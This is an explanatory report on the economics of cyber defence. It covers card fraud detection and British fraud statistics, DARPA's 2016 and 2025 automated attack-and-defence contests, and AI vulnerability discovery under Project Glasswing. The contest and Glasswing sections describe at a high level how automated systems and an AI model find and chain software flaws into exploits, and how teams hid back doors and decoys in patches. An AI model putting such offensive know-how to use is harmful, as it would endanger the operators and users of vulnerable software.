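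Security products can also give attackers a way in. Mandiant found that the four vulnerabilities attackers exploited most often in 2024 were all in security products, and that attackers had exploited three of them before the makers knew about them. Palo Alto Networks disclosed one of these flaws on 12 April, and somebody published code demonstrating it the next day. Within two weeks, more than a dozen groups were exploiting the flaw.

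### Tolerable for most

The security industry has neutralized many individual pieces of malware, but not malware as a whole. A virus that every scanner recognizes is nearly worthless, so attackers have to keep paying for new versions and methods. They can evidently afford to, since ransom income in 2025 was only somewhat lower than in 2020 and 2021. The average price of access to a company's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, which suggests that breaking in has not become harder.

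Detection software was also only partly responsible for keeping losses down. Patches, backups, better-designed operating systems and arrests all helped. A cost-exchange ratio would be mostly guesswork because, according to Lohn, estimates of what offensive operations cost differ by a factor of a million. He finds that scholars lean toward thinking attackers have the advantage in computer conflict, but there is no consensus.

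The losses have been tolerable for whole economies. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover did damage equal to less than 0.1 percent of Britain's annual output, and the company resumed production after about five weeks. Smaller firms may not recover. KNP, a British trucking group whose oldest business dated from 1865, collapsed in 2023 after a ransomware attack, and about 700 people lost their jobs.

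## Card fraud and machine-learned fraud detection, from 1992

### How a bank scores a payment

Card fraud is another case in which defenders settle for a tolerable loss, and British banks have measured their losses for more than thirty years. When someone pays by card, the shop's bank sends the details over a network such as Visa's to the issuer, the bank that supplied the card. The issuer has a second or two to reply, and in that time a program estimates how likely the payment is to be fraudulent.

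HNC, a company in San Diego, applied for a patent on such a program in September 1992, the month it introduced its product, Falcon. *Fraud detection using predictive modeling* (Gopinathan, Biafore and colleagues, 1998) describes how the program works. It first turns raw records into variables that predict fraud better, such as the amount spent that day in each type of shop, the usual time between purchases, and the number of refusals at the same shop. It also keeps a profile of each customer's habits, because a large purchase at three in the morning may be normal for one person and odd for another.

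A neural network then combines these variables into a score. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a mathematical function to the next layer. Developers train the network on past accounts whose outcome they know, adjusting the weights to reduce the error in its scores. *Neural Data Mining for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Brause, Langsdorf and Hepp, reports that about one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, so a program that labeled every payment honest would be right 99.9 percent of the time. HNC therefore trained on all the fraudulent accounts but only about ten honest ones for each of them.

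The issuer approves payments with low scores and refuses those above a threshold. For payments that score in between, it can ask for proof of identity, such as a one-time passcode sent to the customer's phone. HNC's program also listed the main reasons for each score so that a human analyst could review it. When the program detected too little fraud or raised too many false alarms, it built a new model from more recent data.

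### The first neural networks

Before 1993, Mellon Bank in the United States flagged any account with more than four transactions in a day. American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* reports that this rule flagged up to 1,000 transactions daily. Staff made about 150 phone calls a day to check them and found one fraud a week, or about one per 1,050 calls. The bank then installed a neural network from Nestor. The network flagged about 400 accounts a day, and staff found four frauds in 120 calls, or one per 30 calls.

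Sushmito Ghosh and Douglas Reilly of Nestor described the trial at Mellon in a 1994 paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network*. They trained the network on transactions from accounts that the bank had labeled as honest or fraudulent, including cases of stolen, counterfeit and intercepted cards. They then tested it on all account activity in the following two months. It found about ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the bank's rules had, with a twentieth as many false alarms. Testing on later data was sensible, since a model can do well on the frauds it was trained on and miss new ones.

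Mellon expected its fraud losses to fall by 40 percent in 1993. Colonial National Bank, which used Falcon, reported that losses from counterfeit cards and cards that never reached the customer fell by up to 50 percent. These are the banks' own numbers, and neither bank had a comparison group, so other precautions may explain some of the drop. But Mellon's improvement in frauds found per call is too large to explain away easily.

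Before Falcon, HNC had used neural networks to find tanks hidden among boulders and trees. Falcon used one model based on the individual cardholder and another based on fraud at all of HNC's clients. By late 1993 it was monitoring 25 million accounts for nine major clients, who paid between $250,000 and $2 million and typically recovered the cost within a year. According to Machine Learning Times, rival banks had agreed to pool their data, so a trick that worked against one bank helped train the detector that protected the others. FICO, which later bought HNC, reports that more than 10,000 institutions now contribute data.

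### A falling rate and a rising total

British card fraud losses have fallen by more than four-fifths as a share of card spending since 1991. The figures for 1991 and 2000 come from Levi and Handley's *Criminal Justice and the Future of Payment Card Fraud* (2002), those for 2004 and 2006 from Professional Security, and those for 2008 from The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* (2009). The latest figures are from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banks' trade association.

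| Year | Fraud losses on British cards | Loss per £100 spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | £166 million | 33p |
| 2000 | nearly £300 million | 14.5p |
| 2004 | about £505 million | 14.1p |
| 2006 | about £428 million | 9.5p |
| 2008 | £610 million | 12p |
| 2020 | £574 million | 7.6p |
| 2025 | £595 million | 5.7p |

Total losses nevertheless rose to 3.6 times their 1991 level. The figures imply that card spending grew about 21-fold, from £50 billion to just over £1 trillion, while the loss per pound spent fell to about a sixth of its earlier level. Consumer prices more than doubled over that time, so the real increase in losses was much smaller. The latest change in the rate is uncertain. FICO's *UK Demonstrates Resilience in the Face of Relentless Social Engineering Tactics* reports a slight rise in 2025, from 4.51p to 4.61p, apparently because it uses a different measure of spending.

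Machine learning was only one cause of the long decline. In *Prevention of Plastic Card Fraud* (1998), Levi and Handley examined the steepest part of it, from 1991 to 1996, when the share of card transactions that shops had to clear with the issuer rose from 10 to 45 percent. Scoring depended on this change, because an issuer can't stop a payment it learns about only afterward. Safer delivery cut losses on intercepted new cards from £32.9 million to £10 million, and shops got faster warnings about stolen cards. Part of the later decline may have come from a shift to debit cards rather than from better defenses. In 2000, debit cards lost half as much per pound spent as credit cards, and people have since started using them for everyday shopping.

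The worldwide rate has not fallen so steadily. The Nilson Report, a trade publication, put it at 4.46 cents per $100 in 2010, after a decade of decline, according to PYMNTS's *U.S. Leads the World in Credit Card Fraud, states The Nilson Report*. The rate had risen to 6.97 cents by 2015, and the totals in the Nilson Report's *Card Fraud Losses Reach $24.26 Billion* imply 7.1 cents in 2017. By 2024 it had fallen to 6.43 cents, according to the Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026), though total losses had grown from $7.6 billion in 2010 to $33.4 billion. Nilson's projections for 2034 imply a rate of 5.7 cents and a loss of $48.5 billion.

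### Why the cheapest level of fraud is above zero

When a card issuer sets the threshold for refusing payments, it has to balance fraud losses against the cost of turning away honest customers. Refusing every payment would prevent all fraud, but it would also turn away every honest customer. Suppose an issuer handles a million payments averaging £50, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Each fraud it misses costs £150, and each honest payment it refuses costs £10 in lost fees, phone calls and customers who switch to another card.

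| Screening | Frauds stopped | Honest payments refused | Cost of missed fraud | Cost of refusals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | £150,000 | £0 | £150,000 |
| Lenient | 500 | 1,000 | £75,000 | £10,000 | £85,000 |
| Medium | 700 | 3,000 | £45,000 | £30,000 | £75,000 |
| Strict | 800 | 8,000 | £30,000 | £80,000 | £110,000 |
| Very strict | 950 | 60,000 | £7,500 | £600,000 | £607,500 |

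Medium screening is cheapest, although 30 percent of frauds get through and cost 9p per £100 spent. Going from medium to strict would stop another 100 frauds, worth £15,000, but would turn away 5,000 more honest customers at a cost of £50,000. In general, if *p* is the probability that a payment is fraudulent, the issuer should refuse it when

- *p* × £150 is greater than (1 − *p*) × £10, which means when *p* is above 10/160, or 6.25 percent.

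Asking for proof changes the calculation. If a passcode costs 50p in annoyance and abandoned purchases and always stops the thief, the issuer should ask for one whenever *p* is above 0.5/150.5, or about 0.33 percent. Strict screening then costs the least, at £34,000. A better model or a cheaper check therefore lowers the level of fraud that minimises total cost, but not to zero. This reasoning assumes that every loss is small and recoverable, so it does not apply to a catastrophe.

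Real issuers make very different choices. In 2000, the British credit card issuer with the most fraud per card had about 21 times as much as the one with the least. Levi and Handley attribute this partly to differences in marketing and security. Half of merchants also report problems with refusing honest customers, according to data from the payments company Adyen in American Banker's *Adyen says friendly fraud, AI pose threats*.

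### Chip cards and displacement

A magnetic stripe gives the same data every time, so a thief who copies it has a working duplicate of the card. A chip can use a secret key to authenticate each payment, which a copied stripe cannot do. Between 2003 and 2006, British banks introduced chip cards and replaced the signature with a four-digit PIN.

Some of the fraud moved to purchases by internet, phone and mail, where no shop could check the chip. According to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005), this remote fraud rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million a year later, while total card fraud fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million. All other card fraud therefore fell by £53.6 million. Even if displaced thieves caused the entire £20.4 million rise in remote fraud, it offset only 38 percent of that fall.

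A second displacement of fraud took longer and did more damage. Anderson and Murdoch (2014) explain in *EMV* that forgery became easier once shops accepted PINs, because thieves could steal the PIN along with the card data. They then used cards with copied magnetic stripes in countries without chip cards. ITPro's *Card fraud abroad up claims APACS* (2008) reports that British losses abroad rose by £90.5 million in 2007, accounting for most of that year's 25 percent increase in card fraud. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge (2020) compare introducing the new cards to "bulldozing a floodplain".

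Counterfeiting declined as other countries adopted chips. In 2025 it cost British issuers £4.7 million, less than 1 percent of card fraud losses, while remote purchases accounted for 71 percent.

The United States adopted chips about ten years later than Britain. In 2014 it lost 12.75 cents to card fraud for every $100 in card transactions, compared with 3.73 cents in the rest of the world, according to Nilson figures in ATM Marketplace. Nilson's data for 2024 imply about 10.2 cents for the United States and 5.1 cents elsewhere. The gap narrowed partly because losses rose in the rest of the world. Nilson now points to the large number of online purchases Americans make as a reason for the higher US losses.

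Thieves also go where online security is weaker. AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* reports that online purchases from overseas merchants made up 3 percent of Australians' card spending but 52 percent of the fraud. These purchases lost $10.75 to fraud per $1,000 spent, compared with 75 cents for online purchases within Australia.

### Tricking the customer

Passcodes made stolen card numbers less useful, so criminals began persuading customers to reveal the codes. Thieves now have to defraud more people to steal the same amount, because the average loss in a British remote-purchase case fell from £300 to £132 in about ten years. Over the same period, the number of cases more than doubled, to 3.2 million in 2025.

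Others persuade the victim to send the money by bank transfer, perhaps for a fake investment or for goods that never arrive. This is called *authorized push payment fraud*, and it accounted for 35 percent of British payment fraud losses in 2020 and 45 percent in 2025. In the first half of 2026 its share was 48 percent, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Push payment losses rose by 22 percent from a year earlier, to £316 million, while losses from payments the customer had not authorized fell by 2 percent.

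The same thing has happened within push payment fraud. Banks can now warn a customer when the name on an account does not match the intended recipient. This helps against scams that divert a genuine payment, such as a house deposit meant for a lawyer. Those scams fell from over half of push payment losses in 2020 to less than a quarter in 2025. A matching name does not protect a customer who intends to pay the account holder, believing a false offer to be real. Losses to scams of this kind grew by 35 percent in 2025 alone, to £437 million.

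Displacement has not cancelled out the defenders' gains. Total payment fraud in Britain, including push payments, rose by 6 percent between 2020 and 2025, much less than consumer prices did. But losses have shifted toward frauds for which banks return a smaller share of the money to victims.

### AI-made scams and AI detection in 2025 and 2026

UK Finance does not separately count scams made with AI, so its statistics can show only whether the types of fraud that AI should make easier have increased. Two security companies that contributed a foreword to its report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, describe criminals using AI to write convincing messages and to fake faces when opening accounts. BioCatch's data from nine British institutions show a 62 percent rise in scam attempts in 2025. Confirmed push payment cases rose by only 7 percent. Detection may explain some of the difference, but the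 two series cover different institutions, and BioCatch sells fraud detection.

Frauds that depend on fooling a bank's own checks mostly declined. Telephone banking losses fell by 53 percent in 2025, to £7.9 million, although voice cloning could help criminals get into accounts by phone. UK Finance attributes the fall partly to software that recognizes customers' voices and partly to the declining use of telephone banking. Losses from card accounts opened in someone else's name fell by 17 percent, even though AI makes fake documents easier to produce.

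The industry's figures for unauthorized fraud also suggest that defenders have kept up. If attempted fraud is counted as losses plus prevented fraud, banks stopped 62 percent of it by value in 2022, and 70 percent in both 2025 and the first half of 2026. The prevented amount is less reliable than the loss because it is the banks' own estimate of what thieves would have taken. Nilson's publisher says AI has given the card industry its best models yet, and that criminals "are no longer outpacing the good guys who fight them". He cites a small fall in worldwide fraud losses, from 6.58 cents per $100 in 2023 to 6.43 cents in 2024.

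Among scams against people, push payment cases rose by 25 percent in the first half of 2026, and cases in which the victim pays a fee to obtain a promised larger sum more than doubled. Better AI-written messages may have contributed, but UK Finance mainly emphasizes fraudulent advertisements on social media. Victims of investment scams may also take years to realize what has happened, so some of the newly reported cases are frauds from earlier years.

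These scams are hard for a scoring model to detect because the real customer is using the usual phone and the correct password. Banks look for other signs, such as unusual behavior during the payment, and some get real-time warnings from mobile networks. Cardholders have begun to let AI agents shop for them, which the Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* identifies as a new factor in fraud. A model trained on human shopping habits may struggle to tell such an agent from a thief.

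### The defender owns the network

Card issuers have advantages that few other defenders have. A malware writer can test a new program against antivirus products in private, but a thief can test a bank's scoring only by attempting payments, and each attempt gives the bank information. Customers later report payments they did not make, and the bank can use these reports to retrain its model.

The card networks also let banks reverse many payments by taking the money back from the shop's bank. Banks can delay payments too, and since October 2024 British banks have been able to hold a suspicious transfer for up to 72 hours longer than before. Delay can work even without software. In April 2025, staff at a British branch called the police about two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 and had come back for another £15,000. Officers arrested two men waiting outside in a van.

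Finally, banks can spread their losses. An issuer can cover card fraud losses of 5.7p per £100 out of fees and interest, so no customer has to bear much of them.

Most of these advantages are weaker for push payments. A transfer usually arrives within seconds, and the thief can quickly move the money through other people's accounts or out of the country. Victims got back 61 percent of their losses in 2025, through money recovered from the receiving account or refunds from their banks, which spread the loss but do not reduce the criminal's gain.

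### Who pays for fraud

Liability rules give banks and shops a reason to use these advantages. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, compared cash machine fraud in Britain and the United States in the early 1990s. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show the customer was at fault, while British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure. He argued that British banks grew careless as a result and suffered more fraud.

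The card industry used liability rules to spread chip cards. From January 2005, British shops that could not read chips had to pay for fraud that a chip would have stopped, and American networks introduced a similar rule in 2015. Levi and Handley noted in 2002 that the networks generally charged fraud losses on remote purchases back to the retailer. This gave retailers a strong reason to screen orders but weakened card issuers' reason to help them.

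British banks now almost always refund victims of unauthorized fraud. Since October 2024 they have also had to refund most victims of push payment scams, up to £85,000, if the money went to another British account. In the first year they repaid 88 percent of the losses the rule covered. Push payment losses have kept rising since then, so liability has not stopped these scams, though it may have slowed their growth. The scams banks are best placed to detect have declined, which fits the theory that companies work hardest to prevent losses they have to pay for.

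UK Finance, the banks' trade association, wants technology and telephone companies to share the cost, because 66 percent of push payment cases in 2025 began online and another 17 percent by phone or text. Banks would obviously benefit from this, and the cases that began online accounted for only 32 percent of the money lost. Still, social media companies can remove a fraudulent advertisement before anyone sees it, while a bank usually can't intervene until the victim tries to pay.

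## DARPA's automated attack and defense contests, 2016–2025

### The 2016 final

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven teams had each built a machine that could find, exploit and patch software flaws without human help. Each machine defended its own copies of a set of programs while attacking the other six machines' copies. No team had the kind of advantage a bank has over card thieves, who have to use a system the bank runs. About 5,000 security professionals watched, according to DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), and the teams competed for nearly $4 million.

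Over 96 rounds of at least five minutes each, the machines received 82 programs they had never seen before, as compiled machine code without the source code that programmers write. The programs ran on an operating system that DARPA had created for the contest, which gave them only seven basic functions and no way to store files. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), an account by the university researchers who came third, reports that many of them thought this simplicity did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

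The machines sent their attacks, patches and network filters to the organizers, who ran them. An attack succeeded if it took control of a rival's program in a prescribed way or read four bytes from a secret page of memory. These tests represented taking over a computer and stealing a secret from it. When a machine submitted a patch, its rivals could download the patched program and search it for remaining flaws.

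### What a patch cost

For each program in each round, a machine scored

- 100 × availability × security × attack.

*House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), written by some of the organizers, explains how they chose these terms. Availability ran from 0 to 1, and fell if a patched program failed tests of its normal functions or needed over 5 percent more time or memory. Security was 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round and 1 if any did. The attack term rose from 1 to 2 with the number of rivals the machine exploited. Installing a patch took the program offline for one round, which scored zero, because the organizers wanted to imitate businesses that must avoid downtime.

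Suppose a program is in play for ten rounds and the machine defending it makes no successful attacks of its own.

| What the defender does | What happens | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the flaw alone | Nobody exploits it | 10 × 200 = 2,000 |
| Leaves the flaw alone | Rivals exploit it in five rounds | 5 × 200 + 5 × 100 = 1,500 |
| Installs a perfect patch at once | One round offline | 9 × 200 = 1,800 |
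| Installs a patch that slows the program | Availability falls to 0.8 | 9 × 160 = 1,440 |
| Installs a patch that breaks the program | Availability falls to 0 | 0 |

The slow patch loses more points than the flaw, even though rivals exploit the flaw half the time. If *p* is the probability that rivals will exploit the program in five rounds, leaving it alone earns 2,000 − 500*p* points on average. A perfect patch earns 1,800, so it is worth installing only when *p* is above 40 percent.

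Shellphish expected rivals to exploit about 70 percent of the programs, so its machine patched nearly everything. The machines in the contest exploited only 20 of the 82 programs, or 24 percent. Shellphish lost around 17,000 points to downtime. It also had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much.

### An idle machine would have come third

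fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, used the published data to work out what a machine that did nothing at all would have scored. The answer was 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. Shellphish made a similar calculation and got 255,678, which would also have come third.

| Machine | Final score | Programs it exploited | Its own programs that rivals exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
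| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| *Idle machine (fuzyll's estimate)* | *258,500* | *0* | |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

Shellphish's machine exploited the most programs and lost the fewest, yet it scored lower than a machine that did nothing would have. In the team's own simulation, it would have come second with 267,065 points if it had never patched. It would have won with 271,506 if it had patched each program only after attacking rivals through the same flaw, since the attack could show rivals how to exploit that flaw. Price and colleagues conclude that machines should have patched only after being successfully attacked. Shellphish had considered and rejected this approach because a machine could not easily tell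 when a rival had exploited it.

These estimates may slightly overstate how well the idle machine would have done. Some attacks may have failed because every rival had already patched the flaw, and those attacks would have worked against a machine that never patched. Shellphish doubts there were many, since the winner patched only ten programs. The placings below first are also uncertain, because the organizers had trouble measuring performance. Before any team could have installed a patch, availability scores for identical programs already differed by up to 1.6 percentage points between teams. Shellphish had the lowest scores, and it calculates that having the highest instead would have gained it more points than separated second place from third.

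*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) concludes that reducing security to a single number can reward bad security. fuzyll defends the game's design and thinks the idle machine did well because the real ones were still so incomplete. Both points seem right. The organizers knew of flaws in every program but deducted points only for those that a machine exploited, so when attackers were weak, a machine could score well without fixing them. An idle machine would have scored zero in the qualifying round, where the organizers tested patches against their own attacks.

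### How Mayhem found flaws and decided when to patch

ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, built Mayhem, which won the $2 million first prize. Mayhem combined two ways to find flaws. *Fuzzing* feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. It is fast, but it rarely gets past a check that only a few inputs satisfy. *Symbolic execution* treats the input as an unknown, follows how the program uses it, and solves for values that lead to a chosen point in the code.

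For example, suppose a program reaches a flaw only if 3*x* + 7 equals 3,000,007, where *x* is a 32-bit number from the input. A fuzzer picking numbers at random has one chance in 4.3 billion of finding the right value on each try. Symbolic execution solves the equation and supplies *x* = 1,000,000. But it can face too many paths to explore, because each independent yes-or-no check doubles the number of paths through a program, so thirty checks produce about a billion paths.

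Mayhem's fuzzer and symbolic executor shared any input that reached new code, using a database described by Defense One (2016). The symbolic executor often got past a difficult check, and the fuzzer then explored the code behind it. Brumley (2018), in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, reports that fuzzing found 67 percent of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution 33 percent. Brumley, who co-founded ForAllSecure, points out that these shares credit only the last step. Many of the fuzzer's finds depended on inputs that the symbolic executor had produced earlier.

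Mayhem prepared several patches for a program. Some added general protections that make many kinds of flaws harder to exploit, and others added a safety check where a particular bug occurred. Mayhem ran automatically generated tests on each version to measure how much the patch slowed the program and whether it broke any functions. If a patch added 5 percent or more overhead, Mayhem might keep the flawed original unless it found signs of an attack.

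This restraint helped Mayhem keep its lead after it malfunctioned. It had earned that entire lead in the first half of the final. Partway through the final, it began receiving data too slowly to act, and it made its last successful attack in round 49. By fuzyll's figures, it scored only slightly less than an idle machine would have from round 50 onward, a gap of fewer than 300 points over 46 rounds.

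### Mayhem against human teams

Mayhem then played against 14 human teams in the annual hacking tournament at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas. *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016), by LegitBS, the group that ran the tournament, records that Mayhem came last with 72,047 points. The team just above it scored 73,368, and the winners, a team from Carnegie Mellon, scored 113,555. LegitBS adds that Mayhem was ahead of human teams at many times during the tournament. Communications of the ACM reports that the result did not surprise DARPA's Mike Walker, who called the contest a first step.

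The human teams had to play in the machines' format, on DARPA's simplified operating system, so Mayhem would probably have done worse in an ordinary tournament. Brumley, who also advised the winning team, thought people were better at deciding where to look and inventing new kinds of attack, while Mayhem was better at keeping track of complicated details. At one point the human players suspected a line of code but could not work out how to exploit it, and Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second.

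### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025

Seven years after the first contest, DARPA and ARPA-H, the American agency for advanced health research, started another, the AI Cyber Challenge. It asked teams to combine language models with tools such as fuzzers and work on the source code of real open-source software. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it. Seven of 42 teams advanced from the semifinal in August 2024 and received $2 million each, according to DARPA (2024).

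The final ran for about 143 hours in 2025. The organizers planted 63 flaws in programs that hospitals and critical infrastructure depend on. They modeled most of these on past flaws but wrote them afresh so that a language model could not rely on memorized answers. Some tasks covered a whole program, while in others the system had to find what was wrong with a recent change to the code. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. Teams could not intervene after deploying their systems (*PatchIsland*, 2026).

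An input that triggered a flaw earned up to 2 points, and a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program earned up to 6. A system could gain up to 7 more by correctly linking its findings about the same flaw, or lose up to 7 by linking them wrongly. Late submissions earned less, and a high rate of wrong submissions reduced a team's total. Installing a patch involved no downtime, so there was no reason to leave a known flaw unpatched.

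All seven systems used fuzzing. In six of them, language models also wrote short programs that generated promising inputs, such as a valid spreadsheet file that would get past a program's first checks. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) tried fuzzing alone on the same 63 flaws and detected 34. Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs usually had to satisfy more complicated rules. The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing alone missed. Fifteen of these were in tasks that showed the systems the recent code change, which gave them a strong hint about where to look.

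### Team Atlanta's win

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won $4 million with a system called Atlantis. It ran many independent methods side by side, including eight different patching agents, so that one could succeed where another failed. It scored nearly 80 percent higher than the runner-up, the New York company Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues, who include Team Atlanta members and contest organizers, attribute most of the gap to breakdowns in the other systems.

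| Team | Score | Known trouble during the final |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | Failed on every task from one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | Scored little after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | Scored little after the fourth phase, and lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 153.7 | Lost 13.5 points for inaccuracy |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | Wrong setting for its language-model budget |
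| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | Submission bug cost most of its patch points |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | Main computer ran out of memory early |

The most likely cause of the trouble at Trail of Bits and Theori was Wireshark, a network analysis program that took up about a terabyte of disk space once a system had prepared it for testing. The scores are therefore a poor guide to which team had the best methods for finding flaws. But they show, as Mayhem's failure did, that a defense running without people needs reliability as well as good methods.

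### Flaws found, flaws patched and cost

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results of all the teams.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

The teams patched 68 percent of all 63 flaws and 80 percent of those they found. DARPA's announcement incorrectly describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws found. Some of the improvement since the semifinal came from a change in the rules. In the semifinal, a team had to trigger a flaw itself to earn points for a patch, while in the final the organizers tested each patch against every team's triggering inputs.

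The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches, and all the patches were for Java programs. Developers had already found and fixed one of the 18 flaws independently. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches from the contest's records.

Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per successful task. A task could be a triggering input, a patch, a judgment on a bug report or a set of linked findings, so one flaw could count several times. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. The total comes to about $6,600 for each of the 54 distinct planted flaws found, but seven systems were duplicating one another's work, so a single reliable system might have cost much less.

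Patches that pass automatic tests can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had two simpler AI tools patch the planted flaws, and experts then rejected 38 to 46 percent of the patches that had passed. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways the tests missed. One patch to an image library produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Of the patches from the contest's two highest-scoring systems, 16 to 21 percent were wrong.

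### Use since the contests

The company ForAllSecure continued to develop Mayhem. Shellphish published its whole 2016 system but called it a "glorified research prototype" because it could handle ordinary Linux programs only if they used very few of the operating system's functions.

DARPA required the 2025 finalists to release their systems as open source, and four did so on the day of the results. It also offered another $1.4 million to teams that could show they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) reuses the contest's Java flaws to compare ways of organizing AI patching systems.

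Everyday use has been harder. Zhang and colleagues explain that the finalists built their systems for large cloud clusters and budgets of hundreds of dollars per task, while many open-source developers need something cheap that runs on one computer. OSS-CRS, a Georgia Tech project, is adapting the systems for these developers. Newer language models may also make much of the software built for the contest unnecessary, since by early 2026 they had become far better at finding and repairing flaws with less help.

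### Contests with and without an opponent

The 2016 contest is the closer test of equal technology. Every machine got each program at the same moment, and all seven teams started from the same fuzzer, AFL. Wiens (2017), in *DARPA CGC Recap*, describes an exchange in which one machine exploited a flaw and its rival installed a general protection as fast as the rules allowed. The attacker changed its method to get around the protection, and the defender then blocked the new attack with a network filter. The whole exchange took less time than a very good human would have needed for the first attack. Wiens, who helped analyze the final, cautions that nobody knows why the machines acted as they did, so they may not have been responding to each other.

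Facing opponents also led teams to behave in ways that a test without opponents would miss. One team put a decoy flaw in most of its patched programs, and several rivals wasted attacks on it. Several teams hid back doors in their patches in case a rival copied them, though no rival did. Shellphish avoided running its heavier analysis on rivals' patched programs because they might contain code meant to crash its tools.

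But the 2016 rules removed some of the advantages that real attackers have. No machine could study a program for months before its owner knew there was anything to find, or concentrate on a single victim. Patching hurt a defender's score a lot compared with being attacked, partly because a successful attack only halved the defender's points for the round, while a company that lost its customers' data could suffer far more.

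Nobody attacked in the AI Cyber Challenge, so its results show only how much a defender might find and fix. If an attacker had run the same seven systems on the same software, it would have known of 54 flaws, of which the defenders would have patched 43, leaving 11 open. But an attacker that can trigger a flaw cannot always exploit it. In 2016 Shellphish's machine found crashes that looked exploitable in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15, partly because of bugs in its own software. The 45 minutes also overstate the defender's speed, because they exclude the time users take to install a patch.

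Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest might let systems attack one another's patches. Systems would then face opponents, as they did in 2016, but on real software, and the results would show how many of the wrong patches an attacker could exploit.

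## AI that finds software flaws, 2025–2026

### Project Glasswing

Eight months after DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ended, real defenders got a much stronger tool for finding flaws, and got it before attackers did. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would share its model Claude Mythos Preview with organizations that build or run important software, rather than release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

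Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long, and some of them might not try to prevent misuse. It wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as they could before then. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In Linux, the model combined several flaws into an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

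Developers had patched these examples before Anthropic described them. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details. The hash reveals nothing useful to an attacker, but if Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they produce the same string and so confirm that Anthropic knew of the flaw in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Glasswing's participants had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by late September.

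### How large the jump was

Mythos Preview's advantage was much clearer in building exploits than in finding flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines about fifteen tests, most of them on building exploits, into one index. On that index, the model is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same spring, was two or three months ahead. Some skeptics saw little difference between the two models because they had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos Preview or used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

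The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws on the public record at 21 large software makers and similar organizations was 2.4 times its 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing paid for far more searching than before, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools.

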